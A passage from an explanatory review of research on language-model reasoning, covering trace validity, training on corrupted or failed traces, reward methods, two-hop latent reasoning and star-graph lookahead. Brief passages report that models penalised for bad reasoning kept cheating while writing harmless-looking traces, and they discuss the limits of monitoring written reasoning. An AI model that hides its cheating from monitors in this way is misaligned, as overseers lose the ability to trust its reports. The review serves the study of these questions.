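| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
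| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

Here swapped traces were worse than no traces. The network trained on them still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but its accuracy was close to chance at 15. One would expect this if short problems fit into a forward pass and longer ones require written intermediate results. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed only the layout of a fixed-size grid, whereas the harder arithmetic problems required more steps in sequence. The form of the answer may also matter, because a network can continue computing while it writes out a long path through a maze, but an arithmetic answer is a single number.

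A trace can be useful without being fully valid. No trace from the networks trained on scrambled traces passed the validator, yet the network trained with 30% of sentences scrambled scored 50 points higher at 15 operations than the one trained without traces. The intact sentences could still carry intermediate results, so this is not evidence that meaningless text raises scores.

Invalid traces became more common on longer problems even when all the training traces were correct. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers followed an invalid trace, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. Of the 750 such cases at 23 operations, 352 had traces that the program could not parse. In 377 others, a step used the wrong quantity. Usually that quantity had the same value as the right one, or a later multiplication by zero removed the mistake. The answer then still follows from the numbers in the trace, and the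 model may well have used the trace even though its explanation is wrong.

Puduppully and colleagues also tested a claim by Ye and colleagues, who designed iGSM, that their models plan. Ye and colleagues had argued this because the models calculate only the quantities the question requires, but the training traces contained only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after training on the original traces. The original questions also always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked for an earlier one instead, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems generated with 20 operations. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity originally asked for. So the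 network had partly learned to calculate towards the end of the chain, but over 96% of its correct answers still contained only what the new question needed. This suggests that the network does select steps to some extent, which may or may not involve planning in advance.

### Wrong answers as training data for pretrained models

Pretrained models can learn a lot from natural-language traces that end in a wrong answer. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) collected 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions to 3,000 maths prompts. Fine-tuning models on only the incorrect solutions produced most of the improvement that the correct ones did. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces with wrong final answers, written by a stronger model, could be better training data than correct human solutions. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the student model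 would itself produce.

Traces with wrong final answers are much less corrupted than the swapped ones, because they still address the right problem and may contain mostly correct steps. The results show that the final answer is a poor filter for choosing training data, but not that irrelevant reasoning is as good as relevant reasoning.

### Teaching a model to search and recover

Other researchers change the traces to teach models what to do after a mistake. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 5 and 8 and a target of 18, a player might add 5 and 8, find that 13 and 2 cannot make 18, and go back to try 2 × 5 + 8. An ordinary training example would contain only the successful solution, but a stream of search also includes the failed attempt and the step back.

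The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 such streams. Only 57% of the streams reached a solution, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The transformer's search accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on optimal solutions. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related effect in pretrained models. These models often miss errors in their own output, and fine-tuning on traces that contain errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%.

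Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, generated the failures from the model's own attempts. Their system, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions and then has it continue from partial ones. A validator identifies branches that break the rules, and the system turns these into examples in which the model must go back to an earlier step. The model can continue, finish or backtrack. When it backtracks, the software deletes the failed branch from its context and can insert a short note about what went wrong.

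Their Blocksworld problems had 3 to 12 blocks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 3,035 problems with solutions of up to 16 actions, then tested it on 2,740 problems that included much longer ones. The model solved none before training, 29.4% after training on correct solutions alone and 50.4% with Pyligent. (The paper's summary gives the gain as 13 points, but its results show 21.)

Most of this gain came without backtracking. About a quarter of the test problems were solved only by the Pyligent model, and it backtracked in about 11% of those successes. Only 14% of its backtracks returned to the exact point before the first wrong step. The additional examples probably made the model better at choosing the next action, so it needed to recover less often. Backtracking mattered more in longer problems, contributing to about half the successes at 28 actions, though there were few of these.

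The evidence for learned recovery is stronger in a task where the model must find a route through a hidden network and sees only the exits from its current position. A legal move can lead to a dead end several moves later. Qwen3-0.6B solved 3.8% of these problems after training on correct routes and 76.5% with Pyligent. With Pyligent, 48% of the model's backtracks went to exactly the right place. Beresnev and colleagues did not train a comparison model on backtracks swapped in from other problems, which would have shown how much the content of the failed attempts mattered.

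### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models by rewarding final answers, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, those four score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes every token in a positive attempt more likely, including any wrong steps in its trace.

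Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze networks, rewarding correct answers but not valid traces. The Wilson network trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but its traces were still never valid. The Searchformer network trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on Searchformer mazes, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. In the Wilson network trained on correct traces, however, validity stayed at about 98%, so rewarding answers doesn't always make traces less valid.

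Rewarding answers can also repair the effects of bad training data. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, introduced mistakes such as multiplying instead of dividing into solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on mixtures of correct and corrupted solutions. Its accuracy, with two attempts per problem, was 43.6% after training on correct examples and averaged 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After GRPO on the original problems, it reached about 60% in both cases. Fine-tuning on eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applying GRPO gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone.

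Misra and colleagues infer that the examples mainly teach the model how to lay out a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches it to reason. The pretrained model probably knew some arithmetic already, and GRPO gave it a chance to replace the false steps with useful ones. So the final score does not show that false steps help a model reach an answer.

The alternative is to reward each correct step, which researchers call process supervision. In a 2022 study that Puduppully and colleagues cite, Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding steps and rewarding answers led to about the same number of wrong answers in school maths, but rewarding answers left more correct answers with faulty steps. Process supervision makes the text more reliable as a derivation, but it doesn't show that the model uses that derivation, because a model could work out the answer in its activations and also write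 steps that satisfy the checker. Penalising bad steps can even hide cheating. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for bad reasoning kept cheating at their tasks but wrote harmless-looking traces.

Altering the steps, as in the experiments with inserted mistakes, tests more directly whether a model uses them, but the results can also be misleading. Many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 12", which the model may copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes tests in which the steps were correct but this last line was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, while one with 32 billion did so in about 1%.

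## Two-hop questions about facts the experimenter taught

Answering a two-hop question takes two facts, the first of which identifies the subject of the second. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Lennon, who links the two facts but is not named in the question, is called the bridge entity. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" straight away may have identified Lennon in its activations, or it may just associate the song with Ono. Researchers can rule out such associations by inventing facts and teaching them to the model. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately, though one model could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

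### Knowing both facts without combining them

Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual measure of this problem in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked models two-hop questions and also asked about each of the two facts separately. The compositionality gap is

gap = (questions where the model knows both facts but gets the two-hop answer wrong) / (questions where it knows both facts)

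They found a substantial gap in several models. Counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show that the gap also exists for longer chains. The paper tested two openly available models, GPT-J-6B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on real-world questions with two to four hops. Llama 3 8B knew both facts for 1,029 of the two-hop questions but got 420 of those wrong, a gap of 41%. Its gap was 59% at both three and four hops. For the older GPT-J, the gap was 56% at two hops, 73% at three and 81% at four.

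Models answer two-hop questions much better when they write out the steps. Balesni and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba on two-hop questions about real-world facts, and counted only questions for which the model knew both facts. They left out reasoning models because users cannot always switch off the chain of thought. When the models had to answer immediately, many scored zero in most categories. With a chain of thought, most models had some success in at least half of the categories. The gap seemed to be smaller in larger models, but this is hard to interpret because a larger model may also have memorised more answers to questions about real-world facts.

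### Right answers without the bridge

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States" in the training data, and the model could give the right answer without working out the year. It could also guess the United States because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

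In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test that removes both shortcuts. They excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data. They also excluded questions that a model could answer by guessing a frequent answer or by using only part of the question.

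The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the facts for 80% of questions where the bridge was a country, but only 5% where it was a year. Yang and colleagues also found that models represented the bridge entity in their activations more often for the types of question they answered well, as one would expect if they were using it.

Filtering can miss texts that link two entities, because nobody can reliably search all of a large model's training data. The entities may appear together under other names or in another language. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using facts they have just made up.

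### Two invented facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 trios, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity.

For 450 of the trios, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, once with an immediate answer and once with a chain of thought. These examples gave the model a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 trios, the training data contained only the two facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each item appeared in 30 different wordings, so there were

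30 × (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) = 68,580

training examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy counts only the model's top answer, so it can miss partial learning. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also measured the loss on the correct answer, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose a model that is only guessing gives the right city a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6. A model that had begun to connect Russ with Showing might raise this to 5%, for a loss of about 3.0, and still name another city. But throughout training, the loss on the correct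 answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions, so there was no sign of even a weak connection.

### One invented fact and one real fact

In another experiment, the researchers invented only the first fact. They made 17 sets of about 20 facts about fictional people. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, is real, and the model could have learned it in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the invented facts alone, without any two-hop examples, and then asked it questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language.

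The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it answered correctly only when it knew the real fact, it combined the two facts in about three out of ten cases where it knew both. The scores varied a lot between types of entity.

The model cannot have read that Odersky created Nadia's favourite language, because Nadia does not exist. Guessing frequent answers does not explain the result either, because the loss was well below the loss on shuffled answers, and shuffling does not change how often each answer appears. Balesni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts could not have produced scores above chance. Some questions about countries may be an exception, since a surname can hint at where someone comes from, though not at their favourite programming language. In one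 of the paper's examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname.

The researchers say that models can combine two separately learned facts if one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the invented fact was always the first hop. They did not test the opposite order, for example by teaching the model that Odersky collects stamps and asking what the creator of Scala collects.

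### Facts that appear together

The researchers also repeated the first experiment with both facts about each trio in the same training document. This time, Llama 3 8B answered some of the new two-hop questions without a chain of thought. Adding details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Accuracy fell when facts about three other trios separated them, and dropped to chance with ten, although the loss was still better than chance.

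These successes are weaker evidence that the model combined the facts. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, a model learning to predict the text can link them directly and bypass Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Yang and colleagues tried to remove the same kind of shortcut, which can form even if no document states where Russ's spouse was born.

In a second test, the researchers did no fine-tuning. They put the facts about 11 trios in the prompt, in random order, and asked about one trio. Llama 3 8B again answered some of the questions correctly. The baseline is about 9%, the accuracy of picking one of the 11 cities at random. The model could not have learned a direct link in training, but it also did not have to retrieve either fact from its weights, because both were in the prompt, where its attention layers could access them.

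Two-hop questions can be hard for models even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then links each of three new people to one of the first three who was born in the same year. For example, if Ana was born in 1962 and Ben was born in the same year as Ana, the model has to give Ben's birth year. Guessing at random among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

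Most of the models scored within five points of this. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, or 0.25 after correcting for chance. Mixing 500 tokens of unrelated text into the statements removed most of their advantage. The same models were almost perfect at repeating a birth year stated directly in the prompt, and the transformers could still do this with the extra text. Their difficulty was therefore in following the link from one person to the other.

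This result may be compatible with Llama 3 8B's success on facts in the prompt, because Meta trained Llama on far more text and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions, whereas Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining. The ability may develop late. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning to the pretraining data early. The result is also weak evidence about much larger systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

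Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of three small models on Wikipedia articles, either one at a time or in packs, and then tested them on questions that required several articles. They built each pack from a list of articles relating to the same question. With Llama 3.2 3B, packing six articles together raised accuracy on one set of questions from 62% to 79%.

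The gain depended on letting the model attend to one article while processing another. When the researchers blocked this in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, packing two articles together made little difference. The packs also had to change between passes through the data. Training Gemma on the same packs in the same order on every pass gave slightly lower accuracy than training on single articles.

The models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so these results are not evidence about reasoning within a forward pass. Prato and colleagues call the reasoning latent because the models had no access to the articles during the test. Packing helped the models choose the right articles, and small packs also helped them reproduce the contents more accurately. These two effects alone could explain much of the improvement in their answers.

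### What the success and the failure prove

The table compares the four conditions in which Balesni and colleagues asked for an answer without a chain of thought. The last column shows whether the model could have learned to connect the first entity directly to the answer.

| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop answers | Direct link possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level | No |
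| Both invented, in the same training document | Some correct | Yes |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Some correct | No |
| The first invented, the second from pretraining | About 20% correct | No |

The last condition gives the best evidence of latent reasoning, because it shows that Llama 3 8B can sometimes retrieve a bridge entity, use it to retrieve another fact and give the answer without writing the bridge down. One well-controlled success refutes the claim that such models can never do this. It does not show that they do it reliably. It also does not show how many facts they can chain together, which graph puzzles like the one Xu and colleagues used measure better. The result is not evidence of planning either, because the question already specifies which facts to look up and in what order.

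The failure with two separately learned facts shows that a model can know both facts and combine them in writing, yet be unable to combine them without writing. It does not show that the network has too few layers for two steps, because Llama 3 8B managed two steps when the second fact was real. The result also applies only to this way of teaching the facts.

The difference matters for people who monitor a model's written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn against concluding from the failure alone that any multi-step reasoning has to appear in the text, and point out that the facts a model would need for harmful behaviour may be in its prompt or easy for it to recall. They suggest testing monitoring directly, by having models attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

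### Why the second step can fail

One explanation is that the model identifies the bridge entity too late. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction. If the network works out in layer 20 that Lennon performed *Imagine*, but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10, the computation has already passed the layer it needs. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found evidence for this. The models often identified the bridge entity, but later layers did not use it. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one let the models answer more questions correctly.

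Random placement of facts across layers cannot explain a complete failure, however. The first fact would be stored in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so the model should get roughly half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained only the first 12 or so layers on facts about who was married to whom, and only the next 12 on facts about where the spouses were born. The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

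The experimenters then added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. Because it mostly failed to identify the bridge entity on the test questions, the experiment does not show whether identifying it would have enabled the model to answer.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the network represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to Hay as an input. A two-hop question requires it to use its own output as an input, and the two representations may not match. Writing "Hay" in a chain of thought solves this, because the word then enters the network at the first layer like any other word.

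Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested a similar idea in small eight-layer transformers. They trained the models from scratch on 40,000 facts about made-up entities and 273,600 two-hop questions. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but the two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts. This let them test the models on new questions in which one or both facts had never been part of a two-hop question during training.

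| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and in two-hop questions | Alone and in two-hop questions | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Alone only | Alone and in two-hop questions | Improved later in training | 97% |
| Alone and in two-hop questions | Alone only | Near chance | 97% |
| Alone only | Alone only | Near chance | 84% |

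Whether the standard network succeeded depended on the second fact. The researchers found from its activations that the lower layers identified the bridge entity at around layer 5, and the upper layers then had to use it to find the answer. But when the network learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output token, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact.

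Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers continued training only the upper layers on the remaining 5% of facts, which they supplied as activations instead of words. The network then did substantially better on the questions it had been failing, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. In the second, they built a looped network, in which the upper four layers have the same weights as the lower four, so the second pass through these weights can use any fact that the first pass could.

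The looped network also represented the bridge entity much more similarly as an intermediate result and as an input, which fits the suggestion by Balesni and colleagues. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarity between the entity's two representations was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. On questions built from real facts, where both facts had appeared only on their own, looped networks still scored 62% to 66%.

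The other experiments fit this pattern. In the failed test by Balesni and colleagues, neither fact had ever been part of a two-hop question, as in the last row of the table. The successful test resembles the second row if the pretraining data contained enough text that didn't name Scala but required the model to use facts about it. This is plausible, but nobody has checked. If it is true, the model should also fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one, an order Balesni and colleagues did not test. The large difference between countries and years could have a similar cause, if texts more often require a model to work out a country and then recall something about it.

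All these explanations assume that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. Liu and colleagues questioned this assumption for longer chains by copying activations from different layers into a separate prompt and letting the model continue the text, to see which entities the activations contained. On four-hop questions, they could read the final answer at the end of the question from about layer 4 of Llama 3 8B on average, but could read the first bridge entity, at the last word of the starting entity, only from between layers 5 and 6. A model that worked through the links strictly in order would find the first bridge before the answer.

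The researchers suggest that the wording of a question can make some answers likely before the model has worked out the links. In a question about a country's capital, for instance, the word "capital" might make well-known capitals more likely before the model has identified the country. When the researchers corrupted the early activations near the end of the question, GPT-J became less likely to give the right answer, especially on questions with more hops. The effect was much weaker in Llama. An answer that can be read from the activations is therefore not necessarily the reason for the model's choice.

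This finding does not overturn the explanation that the bridge entity comes too late in two-hop questions. On those questions, Liu and colleagues found that the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as usual, at around layer 5 in Llama, with the answer at around layer 10. On longer chains of real facts, however, the finding suggests that some correct answers come partly from associations.

### Whether fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones

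Invented facts are a good control only if models use them the same way as facts from pretraining. Facts in pretraining appear in many different texts, alongside related facts, whereas each fact in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues appeared in 30 wordings made from templates, all within a short period of extra training.

Balesni and colleagues give two reasons to think the facts are similar. The models could reason about the invented facts in a chain of thought, so they had learned more than a set of sentences. Facts from both kinds of training also show the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B.

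But their own results show some difference, because the model could sometimes use a real second fact but never an invented one. In preliminary tests, neither the learning rate, the number of passes through the data nor the use of different wordings explained this. The invented facts may also have appeared in too few two-hop questions. In the experiment with the trios, the training data had one two-hop question for every two facts used in such questions, so the model could have memorised these answers without learning a general method. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues had 7.2 two-hop questions for every such fact.

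Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole cause, however. The small transformers failed in much the same way, although they had learned everything in a single training run. Even with 7.2 questions per fact, they could not use a second fact that had appeared only on its own in training. Models can also fail with real facts from pretraining, as shown by the 5% score when the bridge was a year. Invented facts may therefore be a reasonable substitute for real facts that appeared only in isolation during training, but a poor one for facts that the model often had to use as part of something else.

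A more direct test would add invented facts to the pretraining data of a large model and control which of them appear together and which appear in two-hop questions. According to Allen-Zhu, training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, so such an experiment would be expensive but possible.

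## Finding a path when only the answer is supervised

Unlike two-hop questions, star graphs can require any number of consecutive steps, and the prompt contains all the information the model needs. Xu and colleagues trained models on these puzzles, supervising only the final answer and keeping the number of steps fixed within each training run. No model learned to solve puzzles of more than five steps by training on them. But models trained only on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight, and another group trained a much smaller model to look 256 steps ahead by starting with easy problems. The limit therefore seems to come mainly from what models can learn from final answers, and less from what a network can compute in one forward pass.

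### A star graph and how to solve it

A star graph is the branching puzzle that Xu and colleagues used, with k equal branches of m nodes each. This one has k = 3 and m = 3:

```
       4 --- 9 --- 22
      /
    17 --- 31 --- 6 --- 13
      \
       8 --- 25 --- 2
```

The model sees only a shuffled list of links:

25 8, 17 31, 9 4, 13 6, 8 17, 22 9, 4 17, 31 6, 2 25

The prompt also gives the centre, 17, and the target, 13. The answer is the first node on the path from the centre to the target. The easiest method is to work backwards. Node 13 is linked only to 6, whose other link is to 31, and 31 is linked to the centre, so the answer is 31. A solver that started from the centre would have to follow up to three branches to find the one that ends at 13.

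If 4 and 8 were dead ends, a model could choose 31 because it was the only neighbour that had further links. With branches of equal length, the model has to connect the centre's neighbours with a target m links away, so m sets the lookahead depth. The tests start at m = 3, because with two-node branches the answer would appear next to the target in the list.

### Why next-token training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, but in their version the model had to write the whole path from the centre to the target. They trained several networks on up to 200,000 graphs of a single size, including small transformers, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks fitted their training data, but on new graphs of the same size they picked the right branch only about one time in k.

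Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed teacher forcing, the usual training method, in which the network predicts each token while seeing the correct tokens before it. If the path is 17, 31, 6, 13, a network predicting the third node already sees 31 and only has to look up the other node linked to it. They named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat. To confirm that networks used it, they gave trained networks a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

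Only the choice of the first node requires lookahead, and training on that choice does not reward partial progress. Suppose the solution is a chain of five lookups and the network could use any of ten operations at each position. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible chains, and a chain with four correct operations picks the right branch no more often than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that learning from the first node alone takes exponentially long, assuming that the network must search blindly through such combinations.

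Two changes to the training showed that the task itself is easy. When the networks had to write the path backwards, as 13, 6, 31, 17, each node was one lookup away from the previous one, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. When the researchers hid the earlier nodes of the path during training to make the cheat impossible, some networks solved the easier graphs. Frydenlund (2024) also proved in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* that a transformer can in theory solve the task.

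### Mixing easy and hard graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got a more positive result on a similar task. They generated graphs of up to 41 nodes that required between 1 and 20 steps of lookahead, with each number of steps equally common. A transformer with only six layers learned to name the next node almost perfectly on new graphs. Another, trained on graphs requiring up to 12 steps, also handled 13 and 14 steps but no more.

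The researchers changed individual attention weights and parts of the input to work out how the network did it. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it (or that it can be reached from), and each layer merges overlapping sets. In the example above, if the set for 13 contains 6 and the set for 6 contains 31, merging them connects 13 to 31. If every merge combines the largest sets available, the distance covered can double at each layer, from one link to two, four and eight.

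Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a similar result for transformers with weights set by hand. For three or more layers, their construction can look ahead

1 + 2^(layers − 3)

steps, which is 33 for a network with eight layers. This does not show that training would find such weights. It does show that having only eight layers need not limit a network to three or four steps.

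Mixing depths helps because it rewards a network for learning part of the method. A network that can do one lookup already solves the shallowest problems, and repeating the lookup once lets it solve slightly deeper ones. Xu and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. An ordinary curriculum presents easy problems before harder ones.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) tested this explanation on star graphs. Small transformers trained in the standard way failed even on graphs with two branches of four nodes, although each saw 100 million newly generated samples. They could learn the task when the training graphs had branches of different lengths. They could also learn it on small graphs when the training target was a random node on the branch rather than always the last, since targets near the centre make easier problems. The Clever Hans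 cheat was still available in both cases, so Frydenlund concludes that blocking it is unnecessary as long as the training includes easier parts of the task.

But mixing depths may not fully explain the difference between the earlier results. In most language models, each position in the text can use information only from earlier positions, but Saparov and colleagues removed this restriction. Frydenlund kept it and found that the task became learnable when the links of each branch appeared in order, so the restriction causes some of the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues also trained their networks on as many as 883 million examples.

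### One depth per training run

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model could discover the method without easier problems to build on, so each training run used graphs with a single number of branches and a single branch length. The model had to name only the first node, which ruled out the Clever Hans cheat. They began with branches of three nodes and tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. If a model succeeded with at least one of these numbers of branches, they started again from its original weights with branches one node longer.

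Their measure of success is called latent planning capacity. Suppose a model gets n of N test graphs right. The probability that a guesser would do at least as well is

P(X ≥ n) = Σ C(N, i) (1/k)^i (1 − 1/k)^(N − i), summed over i from n to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i graphs out of N. A model has latent planning capacity at depth m if this probability is at most one in 100,000 for at least one number of branches. On 100 graphs, this requires 72 correct answers with two branches or 26 with ten. Passing the test means that the model does better than chance, and not necessarily that it solves the puzzle reliably.

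The table shows the greatest depth at which each model passed. All but GPT-5.4 trained on the puzzle.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none (three solved examples in the prompt) | 7 |

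The small transformer's result can be reconciled with the earlier failures. The new finding is that it succeeded on graphs with branches of three nodes. It failed when branches had four nodes, as they did in Bachmann and Nagarajan's test of the first step and in the smallest graphs on which Frydenlund's networks failed.

Larger models solved graphs with many more branches, but only slightly longer ones. The small transformer could not solve graphs with ten branches of three nodes, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved them perfectly. But GPT-4o, though much larger than the small transformer, could only find paths two steps longer. Prompt length does not explain this limit, because fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 0.98 (corrected for chance) on graphs with ten branches of five nodes, which have 51 nodes in total, but 0.08 on graphs with two branches of six nodes, which have only 13.

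### Sudden success or none

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which raised its accuracy on new graphs to 1/k. In successful runs, accuracy stayed there for a while and then jumped to nearly 100%. In failed runs, accuracy stayed at 1/k while the network memorised its training graphs. Its errors on the training graphs kept shrinking while its predictions on new graphs got worse.

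One would expect this pattern if partial progress does not reduce the network's errors. A network that traces the path halfway back from the target still cannot identify the correct neighbour of the centre. Training therefore does little to reinforce the half-finished method, while memorising even a few graphs reduces errors immediately.

The learning curves also show that adding branches and lengthening them cause different failures. With ten branches, the small transformer never finished the first stage. With longer branches, it learned to name a neighbour of the centre but never learned the full method. The larger models failed only in the second stage. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or a wider network did not enable it to solve four-node branches, and some of these changes made it worse at three-node branches.

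### Signs of tracing backwards

To find out how the small transformer solved the puzzle, Xu and colleagues measured its attention at the last token of the prompt. They calculated the share of attention to the listed links that went to links on the correct branch. This share is 1/k if the network attends equally to all links. It was close to 1/k in failed runs and substantially higher in successful runs with three or more branches. In successful runs with four or five branches, attention also moved from the target in the earlier layers towards the centre in the later ones.

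This fits the backward method but does not prove it. Unlike Saparov and colleagues, the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed. They also looked only at the last token, so they would have missed any merging of information at earlier positions. With two branches, the share was about one half even when the network succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may have checked one branch and, if the target was not there, chosen the other by elimination.

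The larger models' errors support the same conclusion. The researchers took models that had learned one depth and tested them on deeper graphs. Qwen 2.5 7B often named a node that was not next to the centre, and 95% of its errors were on the correct branch. In the example above, this would mean tracing back from 13 but stopping at 6. Models that had never got past the first learning stage did not make such errors.

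The 95% figure may be unreliable, because the paper's formula for classifying errors uses the number of branches where one would expect their length. This could be a misprint, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, they would have assigned some errors to the wrong branch. The scores on deeper graphs are better evidence. Several were well below what guessing among the centre's neighbours would give, so the models were applying some method that failed systematically.

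### Discovering a method and executing it

Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a method during training and executing it afterwards. Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o never did better than chance when trained directly on graphs with branches of six nodes. But after training only on five-node branches, both did better than chance on branches of six, seven and eight nodes. (One passage implies that GPT-4o reached nine, although the paper's summary gives eight as the limit.) Both were also nearly perfect on branches of three and four nodes, so they had not learned a routine that worked only for five steps.

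This is the best evidence that discovery was the obstacle at six steps. The same network can solve at least some six-step problems in one forward pass, but it does not learn how from training on six-step problems alone. Execution is also limited, because accuracy falls as the branches get longer.

With trace supervision, a model does not have to discover for itself how to find the path. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the target, such as "13 6 31", where the last number is the answer. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even with branches of 20 nodes. The small transformer solved most such graphs but failed when there were ten branches. Writing the path makes each step a single lookup that is corrected separately in training, so this result shows that the procedure is easy to teach, but not that the model could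 carry out 20 steps without writing them.

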